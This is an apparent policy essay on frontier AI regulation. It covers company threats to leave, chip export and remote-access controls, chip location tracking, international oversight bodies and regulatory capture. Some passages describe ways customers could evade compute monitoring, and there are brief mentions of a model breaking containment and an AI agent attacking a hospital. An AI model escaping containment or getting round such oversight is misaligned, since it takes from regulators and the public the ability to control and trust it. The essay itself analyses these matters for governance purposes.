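Local opposition blocked or delayed 45 American data centre projects worth about $68 billion between April and June, according to a count by the research group Data Center Watch, cited in *Le géant de l'IA Anthropic reconnaît une perte nette colossale*. In September, Oracle invoked force majeure, a clause that excuses a company from its obligations when outside events intervene, over a New Mexico campus meant to supply OpenAI. Environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had complicated plans for the campus's power supply, Raimonde reports in *Anthropic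 IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*.

On 3 November, voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine. The measure in Grove City, Ohio, required approval for any project that exceeded set limits on land, water or power, such as 20 megawatts of power. Democrats who had campaigned partly on limiting construction also won important races in Texas and Georgia. By one estimate, Texas could account for about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030.

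A town's ban on data centres doesn't depend on what a model can do. It applies to a data centre that stores people's holiday photos as well as one that trains a frontier model, and a developer with a perfect safety record would face the same vote.

The day after the election, Google announced that it would invest $15 billion in Malaysia. Reuters' *Google to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028* describes new campuses in two states and more than a gigawatt of added clean energy. The timing is weak evidence that the vote drove the money abroad, because the plan enlarges a $2 billion investment from 2024, according to AFP's *Google unveils $15 billion data centre investment in Malaysia* (2026), and Google had already bought a 157-hectare site there in May 2025, according to ServerNews' *Google вложит $15 млрд в развитие ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026). Malaysia also offers cheaper land,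 available power and tax incentives. Google will owe the same safety duties on a model it sells in California or the EU whether or not the model runs in Malaysia.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, eight days before the vote, is more direct evidence of motive. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that the company told investors it is vulnerable to regulatory changes, moratoriums and power failures because most of its data centres are in the United States, and that it is expanding abroad to depend less on the country. "Regulatory changes" could include safety rules, but the passage is about facilities. The filing lists the "evolving and uncertain regulatory and political environment" as a separate risk, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*.

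A prospectus deserves more trust than a lobbying letter, since investors can sue over misleading statements. But fear of lawsuits also leads companies to list every risk they can think of, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence of its importance. The company's signed deals are more informative. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) reported plans for sites in several American locations, including Texas and New York. A further programme with the investors Macquarie and GIC has "an initial focus on the United States", according to Macquarie's press release. The foreign sites were at the letter-of-intent stage.

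Developers can face local opposition abroad too. Anthropic is to be the main tenant of a 1.44-gigawatt data centre on farmland west of Brisbane, its first in Australia. Residents overwhelmingly oppose it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026). Of nearly 600 public submissions, two supported the project and one was neutral, reports The News' *Anthropic receives huge pushback in Australia*. The project had drawn only five objections in the month before Anthropic was named as its tenant. The objections were mostly about water, electricity, noise, roads and housing, much like those in America.

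Fakti.bg's *Google ще вложи 15 милиарда долара в Малайзия* reports that a Finnish regulator halted work at two Google sites in October until the company completed its environmental assessments. Malaysia's government now approves new projects only after checking that there is enough power and water.

Operators could also move within the United States. Stanislav Kazanov, a technology consultant quoted in Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora*, expects them to try more accommodating states, federal land and sites with their own power plants before they go abroad. He thinks training is the most likely to move abroad, since services for American users need to stay close to them. Arnold Platz, who runs a Hungarian firm that recycles AI hardware, called the trend "diversification, not an exodus". Their caution is more persuasive because both men work in businesses that could gain from construction in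 Europe.

A company driven out by safety laws would have to take a step that changes its duties under them, such as ending sales where those laws apply. Neither Alphabet nor Anthropic announced such a step alongside its plans for new sites.

The new sites could still affect safety regulation later. A developer with all its computers in one country needs years to move its training elsewhere, but one with a spare gigawatt of data centre capacity abroad could move its next training run in weeks. Voters who reject a data centre because of their electricity bills may make it easier for developers to carry out a future threat to train abroad, although American chip export controls limit how much capacity companies can build there.

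### Paying factories not to leave

European governments faced a similar threat from heavy industry. Under the EU's carbon trading scheme, factories and power stations must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. When the EU prepared to auction more permits from 2013, manufacturers warned that the cost would push production abroad. The EU gave free permits to industries it considered at risk. An industry qualified if its carbon costs exceeded 5% of the value it added and its trade with non-EU countries exceeded 10% of its market, or if either figure alone exceeded 30%.

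Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014), in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, tested whether the free permits went to the right firms. They telephoned managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six European countries and asked whether carbon pricing would force the firm to move production or close. They scored the answers from 1, for no effect, to 5, for complete relocation, with 3 meaning a loss of at least a tenth of production or jobs. The average score was a little under 2. They also asked how the answer would change if the firm received free permits for 80% of its emissions.

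The second answer matters more for policy, because a free permit is useful only if it changes a firm's decision. The EU was giving many permits to firms that would have stayed anyway. Martin and colleagues calculated that giving the same number of permits to the firms whose decisions depended on them most could have cut the overall risk of job losses by more than half.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that asks for a lighter audit. One developer might have a 40% chance of leaving under the full audit and a 38% chance under the lighter one, while another has a 15% chance and a 5% chance. The first is more likely to leave, but the lighter audit would reduce its chance of leaving by only 2 percentage points, compared with 10 for the second. If both got the lighter audit, the regulator would lose evidence about the first developer while barely reducing the risk that it leaves. A regulator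 should therefore require a company to show how the particular concession would change its decision, and be wary of granting one to a whole industry because of a general warning.

The study measured what managers said, and managers may have exaggerated even to academics. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) later looked at where multinational companies produced their emissions and found no evidence that the trading scheme had shifted emissions out of Europe. Free permits may have helped prevent such a shift, so this result doesn't prove the original warnings false.

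### Apps that disappeared after the GDPR

In the clearest case of large-scale exit from a digital rule, most of the companies made no public threat to leave. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and applies to any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the developer is based. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019.

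About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. To estimate what users lost, Janssen and colleagues modeled which apps people use and when developers find it worthwhile to launch one. They estimated that in the long run, the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. Much of that loss came from apps that were never launched. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so some of those missing apps would have become popular.

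These figures come mainly from comparing the store before and after the law. The law affected so much of the market that there was no good unaffected group for comparison, and other changes in the same months may explain part of the fall. The estimate also leaves out the value of better privacy.

Frontier developers have far more revenue than a typical app maker, so a fixed compliance cost that would ruin a hobbyist barely affects them. The American state laws also do not apply to most smaller companies. The GDPR result is therefore a poor predictor of whether OpenAI or Google would leave a market. It is more relevant to rules that cover the many small firms adapting frontier models for particular uses, and it supports the trade group's warning that inconsistent state laws burden such firms most.

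Small firms like these rarely have lobbyists to announce their departure. The companies that can get a minister's attention tend to have the most to lose by leaving, so officials who judge the risk of exit by the complaints they receive will overestimate it for large developers and may miss it among small ones. To detect unannounced exits, officials would have to count how many new AI services reach their market each quarter and measure how many days later they arrive than elsewhere.

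## How regulators reach companies and computers abroad

A developer that moves part of its business abroad usually still depends on something its home government can regulate, such as its customers, chip supply or bank. Governments can use that dependence in several ways, some of which could help an AI safety regulator more than others.

### Rules that follow the product

The EU's AI Act is a market-access rule. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. A free chatbot counts if it is offered as part of a commercial activity. Before placing a model on the market, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to keep the technical documents and answer the AI Office's questions.

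Developers can avoid EU duties by staying out of the EU market. If a developer clearly rules out use of its model in the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. A small Dutch software firm could have to assess the risks of a model without having seen how it was trained.

Fines work poorly against a company with no business or assets to lose in Europe. Between 2022 and 2024, privacy regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, about €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU law applies to it. The regulators have struggled to collect the fines.

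The Act's exemption for research and testing leaves a more serious gap. According to Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, it generally also covers internal research models that a developer never sells. But according to the Act's recitals, a company can't treat its own model as internal if it builds the model into a product that depends on it. A developer must also assess risks that arise while it develops a model it later sells.

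A Californian developer could finish a model, use it internally for nine months to run experiments, and then sell Europeans only a smaller one. The Commission can examine the smaller model but may have no right to see the larger one, even though an agent running on the larger model could attack a European hospital from California. California's law covers this case better because it requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU could require the same information as a condition of selling any model there.

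### Whether Washington could stop a company from leaving

Market-access rules don't stop a company from leaving its home country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American president could easily block such a departure and probably would, so developers can't use the threat of leaving as leverage. According to the essay, a company that wanted to escape American control altogether would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it, because renting from American cloud providers would leave the government with power over it.

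The legal part of the argument relies on two powers the president can use without asking Congress. The first is export regulation, which covers advanced AI chips even when a company ships them abroad and still owns them. The second is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president freeze assets and block transactions involving a foreign interest once he has declared an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company could hardly move abroad without such transactions. A court ruled against President Trump's IEEPA tariffs, but Redwood Research considers that a different matter because tariffs are taxes rather than prohibitions like blocked payments.

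The power over chips looks solid, but the power over model weights is more doubtful, since a company can copy them abroad in minutes. Redwood Research assumes that moving intellectual property would be illegal. But in November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, removed the classification that covered model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). IEEPA also bars the president from blocking exports of "informational materials", and two federal courts relied on that exception in 2020 to stop restrictions on TikTok. The government could still send a company an individual order, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

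A frontier developer seems very unlikely to leave in secret. It would need to move millions of chips, along with hundreds or thousands of staff, while smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time.

The company might abandon its American chips and start again elsewhere, so it matters how many chips it already has abroad. Redwood Research reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, but it found no good estimates of where each frontier company's computing takes place. Anthropic's prospectus supports the view that its computing is mostly in the United States, but also shows that the company is expanding abroad, so this may change.

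Washington is not preventing this expansion. A Biden administration rule would have made companies keep at least half their computing in the United States, but BIS never enforced it and formally repealed it in November. Under BIS's new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS released the rule less than two weeks after Google announced its $15 billion investment in Malaysia.

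That exemption also gives a developer a reason to remain American. If it moved its headquarters to Singapore, each new shipment to its data centres there would need a licence. It would also need replacement chips every few years, and Washington could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied them from American equipment and software. A company with half its chips abroad could leave and keep working for a while, but would probably fall behind its rivals.

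The weakest premise is that the president would want to stop the company. Redwood Research expects a departure to be front-page news and notes that both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. The June order shows how quickly officials can act. But a president who dislikes AI regulation could respond to a threat to leave by removing the rule that provoked it, and the company would then get what it wanted without moving any chips.

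The president's powers are also of little use to other regulators. California can't use export law to keep a developer from moving to Texas, and the EU can't use it to make an American company launch a model in Europe. Companies have mostly responded to regulation by withholding products, which these powers don't prevent.

If American developers can't leave, they need more protection from Washington. Like a telephone company that has buried its cables, they would have no easy way to escape an arbitrary decision. Rights to notice, written reasons and appeal would matter more to them because they couldn't restrain the government by threatening to leave.

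### Checking who rents the chips

Chinese companies rented time in Southeast Asian data centres on chips that they couldn't legally import, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A developer could rent computing abroad in the same way to avoid its own regulator, so the American response is a useful test of what duties on cloud providers can achieve.

The BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send covered chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

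The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At about 10^15 operations a second each, 750 chips running at full speed would need more than four years to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26 operations, and about five months to pass the EU's. The rule therefore applies to customers well before they could train a frontier model.

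Exporters have to keep records of how each data centre checks its customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't explain its checks, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping anything. The duty continues after delivery, according to National Law Review. A data centre in Thailand that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will need permission to serve it, even if the chips arrived long before.

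Customers may still find ways around the limit. One could use a shell company to hide its owner, or rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated data centres. Splitting the work across data centres would make it hard to train one large model, because the chips need fast connections to each other, but the customer could still run many copies of a finished model.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain, because it departs from the department's earlier advice that remote access was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the House's January bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate also had to approve it. A court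 could conclude that Congress hasn't yet given BIS the authority to make the rule.

For AI safety, the main weakness of these checks is that they cover who the customer is, when the regulator needs to know what the customer is training. An American developer that rents 100,000 chips in Malaysia passes the ownership check whatever it trains on them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that came closer, requiring American cloud providers to report when foreign customers trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later.

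### What a chip's location reveals

Congress may soon require chipmakers to help the government find advanced AI chips after export. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for these chips. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, cites unnamed sources who said in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

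The department could choose between inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a March 2026 version calls only for "periodic" inspections. A data centre operator who knows when the inspector is coming can move smuggled chips out beforehand.

Regulators can check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to a server. In the usual design, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Because a cheat can't make the signal travel faster, a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has stolen its key.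 A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the company has since announced that specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits, Eastland reports. The industry will now find it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, although software may be easier for a customer to tamper with than a key built into the chip.

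Knowing where chips are answers only some of an AI regulator's questions.

| What the regulator wants to know | Does the chip's location answer it? | What else the regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip still in the country that the exporter named? | Usually | Inspections, if the chip stops replying |
| Who is using it? | No; a customer can rent it from another continent | The cloud provider's customer records |
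| Could the site train a frontier model? | Partly | The number of chips and how they are connected |
| Is the site training a model now? | No | Reports on how the chips are used |
| Is the model safe? | No | Access to the model and the developer's records |

The number of chips at a site limits what anyone can train there. At full speed, 20,000 chips of this kind could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough to cross the state threshold. A thousand chips could perform about 8 × 10^24 in the same time, which is below the EU's threshold. A regulator with a reliable count could ignore small sites and question the operators of large ones.

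*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a way to look for unreported training runs without reading a customer's data. An auditor would send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with such a run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use. Since a busy chip could also be answering customers' questions, a failed challenge would be a reason to investigate further but wouldn't prove secret training.

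American tracking data would also go to the US government. The EU would need an agreement to see it, and the US might be reluctant to help investigate an American developer. Countries that host data centres can collect their own data instead. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

### How American inspectors gained access to Chinese audits

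A regulator may know where a developer's computers and records are and still be unable to inspect them. American financial regulators had this problem with China for more than a decade.

In 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Chinese authorities, citing sovereignty and state secrets, refused to let it inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong firms' work on mainland companies. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for withholding documents. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, but inspections remained blocked.

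In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The Act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. In 2022 the SEC began publishing the names of companies at risk, and by autumn it had listed more than 150.

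In August 2022 Chinese officials signed an agreement with the board that let it choose which audits to inspect, read the auditors' working papers without redactions and interview staff. More than 30 American officials spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had had complete access. Congress then shortened the period from three years to two, so a new refusal would bring a ban sooner.

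In seven of the eight audits, inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The companies' accounts may still have been accurate, but investors had relied on those opinions for years. The board later fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong $7 million because many of their employees had cheated on internal training tests.

The threat also drove some companies off American exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They could raise money in Hong Kong and Shanghai, so an American listing was worth relatively little to them.

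China had good reason to believe the threat. Once the set number of years had passed, the law required the SEC to impose the ban, so nobody could hope to talk officials out of it. The SEC could also carry out the ban entirely within the United States. Dozens of other countries already allowed such inspections, so China could agree to them without accepting unusual terms.

No AI regulator has a comparable threat. The Commission can restrict a model, but it has to decide to first, which gives the developer and the American government time to object. The American state laws don't allow officials to withdraw a model because its developer refused an inspection. An EU law could copy the automatic ban, for example by stopping a developer from launching new models if evaluators have waited more than 90 days for access. The deadline would need to be that short because a developer could release several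 generations of models in three years.

The ban would hurt the EU more than a delisting hurt the United States. Investors in a delisted company still own their shares and can often trade them elsewhere, while a hospital that loses access to its AI model has to find another. Limiting the ban to new models would reduce this problem.

A developer's own government may also block access, as China's did. The June order to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, which would have included the Commission's inspectors. If Washington issued a similar order during an EU evaluation, the company couldn't lawfully comply with both the order and the Commission's demands. The Commission would then have to threaten the company in order to persuade its government. That worked with China, which wanted its companies to keep their access to American investors. It is less clear that Washington would give way to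 protect an American developer's sales in Europe.

### Common standards and the temptation to undercut

When several countries accept the same audit, a developer has less reason to leave any one of them. Suppose a developer sells in five territories that each require a separate $20 million audit. Leaving one saves $20 million. If all five accept the same audit, the developer pays $20 million in total, and leaving one saves nothing on audits because the other four still require it. The shared audit cuts the developer's costs by $80 million, and the regulators lose no evidence if it is as thorough as the audits it replaced.

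Countries can only accept each other's audits if they keep them equally demanding. If one country offers a superficial audit for $5 million and the others have to accept it, every developer has a reason to go there. Each country therefore needs to check the others' auditors and keep the right to refuse a result. European aviation authorities, for example, normally rely heavily on American approvals of American aircraft. But after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, they insisted on their own review and cleared the aircraft about two months after the Americans did.

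Countries still have a reason to undercut a common standard, because they keep the investment while the whole world shares the risk. Suppose a country attracts a developer by weakening its oversight and gains $1 billion a year in jobs and taxes. The weaker oversight adds $5 billion a year to the expected damage worldwide, but only 4% of that, or $200 million, falls on the country itself. The country's net gain is $800 million a year, while the rest of the world bears the other $4.8 billion in expected damage.

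Belfield proposes to change this calculation by controlling access to chips. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate couldn't import the most advanced chips. If losing those imports cost the country in the example more than $800 million a year, undercutting would no longer be profitable. Chips suit this purpose because many steps in their supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers.

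But the United States would have to take part, since American export controls give the proposal much of its force. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an American executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Washington now uses chip controls mainly against China, and doesn't ask importing countries how they regulate AI safety.

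### The global pact and the Technology Stability Board

During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, twenty countries asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain thresholds of ability (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). President Trump told the assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

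Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had already called for a global "technology stability" body that month, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the body would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. By November Carney was describing a more modest minimum: countries should develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons about responding to incidents, NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* reports.

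The EU renewed its own push for a global pact after the American elections that month. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, it hopes for more progress now that the vote has weakened Trump and given Democrats both chambers of Congress. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but warned that it would take time. Her caution seems justified, because a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 of 100 seats, according to Lau and colleagues. The president also decides whether to ratify it, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

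In the meantime, six countries, including Canada and France, have joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and other developers in a voluntary agreement, the "Paris call" of 9 November. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French government's announcement. Japan's prime minister, who took part in the meeting, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. That flexibility may make joining easier, but it makes it harder for countries to accept each other's audits.

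On 3 December Solomon called the Technology Stability Board urgent but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether countries had agreed to create it, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The board is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Financial Stability Board monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. It can't force countries to follow them, so it relies on members to review one another's rules and on the embarrassment of a poor review.

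Banking also shows how countries undercut standards they have already accepted. The EU agreed to tighter international rules on how much capital banks must hold against trading losses, then postponed them twice, from 2025 to 2027, because the United States and Britain were delaying theirs and European banks feared a disadvantage. A board for AI would face the same pressure from developers, who could point to any member that had moved more slowly. It would also need access to unreleased models to do the testing Solomon described, and at first it would probably depend on developers and their home governments for that access.

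## When cooperation becomes capture

Any authority that depends on a few companies for information, staff time and early access has good reason to keep them happy. The same would be true of an international board that relied on developers for access to unreleased models. Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. From outside, it can look much like healthy cooperation, since in both cases officials meet companies, listen to their objections and sometimes change a rule.

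### How companies gain influence over regulators

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the regulation they want because they have more at stake than anyone else. Suppose an audit rule would cost five developers $100 million each and benefit 100 million people by $10 each. The public would gain twice what the developers lose, but few people would write to a legislator over $10, while each developer could hire a team of lobbyists. Meta put $65 million into politics before the November 2026 elections and then took back $25 million, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Voters did organise against data centres that autumn, but they expected a particular project to raise their own bills, whereas the risk of an AI catastrophe is spread across everybody.

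Stigler also pointed out that an industry may ask for regulation, because a government can keep competitors out.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied what happens when officials know something the legislature doesn't, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, an agency sometimes learns how cheaply a firm could meet its obligations. The agency can report this, or stay silent and let the firm keep the extra profit in return for favours. Let Δ be the value of silence to the firm, φ the value to the official of each dollar the firm spends on favours, and s the official's reward for reporting. The official reports honestly only if

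s ≥ φΔ

If an official's silence is worth $100 million to a developer and each dollar of favours is worth 5 cents to the official, the reward for honesty has to be at least $5 million, which is more than any civil servant earns. A legislature can instead make silence less valuable to the developer by writing cruder rules, so that less profit depends on what the agency finds. This is a reason to prefer rigid rules even where honest officials would use discretion well.

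The prospect of a job can be enough of a favour to sway a regulator. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But employers may also want people who have won difficult cases. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) found that among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, hopes of a private career were mostly associated with tougher enforcement, with some signs of leniency. Job moves are hard to avoid in frontier AI because regulators and developers compete for the same few experts.

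Officials can also adopt an industry's views without wanting anything from it. James Kwak calls this cultural capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a volume edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. He argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, regard as high in status or know socially. An official who admires a developer's engineers may accept their account of a risk but question a similar account from a chemical company.

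The threat of exit can also lead to capture, since a company can reward a country for light rules with jobs and exports. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation within the EU. As more companies came and paid high salaries, Ireland had more reason to cater to them, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands felt pressure to match its terms. Officials in Britain and Massachusetts have also held back AI rules while trying to attract developers.

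### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss think people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They reserve the word for regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest. Carpenter's own chapter asks anyone who alleges capture to

- state what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute;
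- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry sought this change, and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

Industry support for a rule proves none of these points. A company may support a good rule because the rule is good or because the company already complies with it. The standard also misses cases where a government softens its rules for fear that a developer will leave, even though the developer never asked for the change. The public loses just as much in these cases, but there is no industry action to point to.

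Carpenter and Moss distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, and weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. They also warn that an industry may prefer to weaken the rules rather than use them to burden competitors. They call this corrosive capture.

The early evidence on AI concerns how companies gain influence. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and nine the management of information. They worried mostly about weak or missing regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

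These interviews record what well-placed people believed before any of the three state laws existed, but they can't show that a particular policy would have been different without the industry. They do suggest looking for the industry's influence in officials' choice of which risks to discuss, since a company that has shaped that choice may never need to lobby against a bill.

### The testing order withdrawn in May 2026

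President Trump was due to sign an order on AI safety on 21 May 2026. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, describes the order as modest. It would have let developers voluntarily share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, and set up a clearinghouse to handle weaknesses found in critical infrastructure. The text expressly ruled out penalties, licensing and compulsory approval before release.

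The administration had consulted the industry on the order, but withdrew it hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, conveyed Silicon Valley's objections by phone, according to Lee. Trump then said the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks had himself accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering."

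The replacement came quickly. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that, two days before House members published a draft AI bill on 4 June, the White House issued an order asking for early access to models. This order, Executive Order 14409, is also voluntary and has a 30-day access period. If a developer had to hold back a model for the whole period and lost $10 million a day, the shorter period would save it $600 million per model.

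Policy clearly moved towards what the industry wanted, and the timing of Sacks's call suggests it helped cause the change. It is harder to say how much it helped, because Trump had come to office promising to leave AI alone and may have needed little persuading. Sacks was no longer in government and had spent his career among technology investors, but he may also have believed what he said about China.

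Whether the public lost anything depends on what officials would have done with the extra 60 days. An agency with enough specialists could have tested the final safeguards properly, while one with too few might only have delayed tools that help defenders. Developers could also have refused to take part under either order.

Corrosive capture is therefore a reasonable suspicion here, but unproven. The most worrying part is that the industry had so little to object to, since the scheme was voluntary and carried no penalties. If a phone call can stop a scheme like that, developers have good reason to expect that a call could also stop a binding one.

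### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly offered members of Congress its own draft of a federal AI safety law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the draft would require developers to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.

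The table compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. The entries for the FRONTIER Act are based on the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Those for Anthropic's draft are based on press reports and the accounts of critics who read it.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
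| How much harm must be at risk before the government can stop a model? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, with the risk imminent | The same numbers, with the risk imminent |
| Who approves evaluators? | Commerce licenses them and can revoke the licence | Evaluators register with Commerce but need no licence |
| Who pays them? | The developer; for the yearly compliance audit, pay can't depend on the result | The developer; pay can't depend on the result |
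| How soon must they report an imminent risk? | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who can suspend a model? | The Commerce Secretary, for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Can officials add detailed rules? | Yes, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Hardly at all |
| Which state rules does it override? | New duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Rules in the same areas and, according to one critic, state orders suspending a model |

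The draft's harm thresholds are the same as those in the state laws, and critics think recent events have made them outdated. Mowshowitz points out that the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the numbers from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He added, in the reply reproduced in thezvi, that the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The Hugging Face attack would presumably have met that test.

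Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The two differ mainly in who controls the evaluators and who can stop a model. Bullock expects that, without licensing, evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He also found some improvements in the draft, including continuous evaluation and better access to information.

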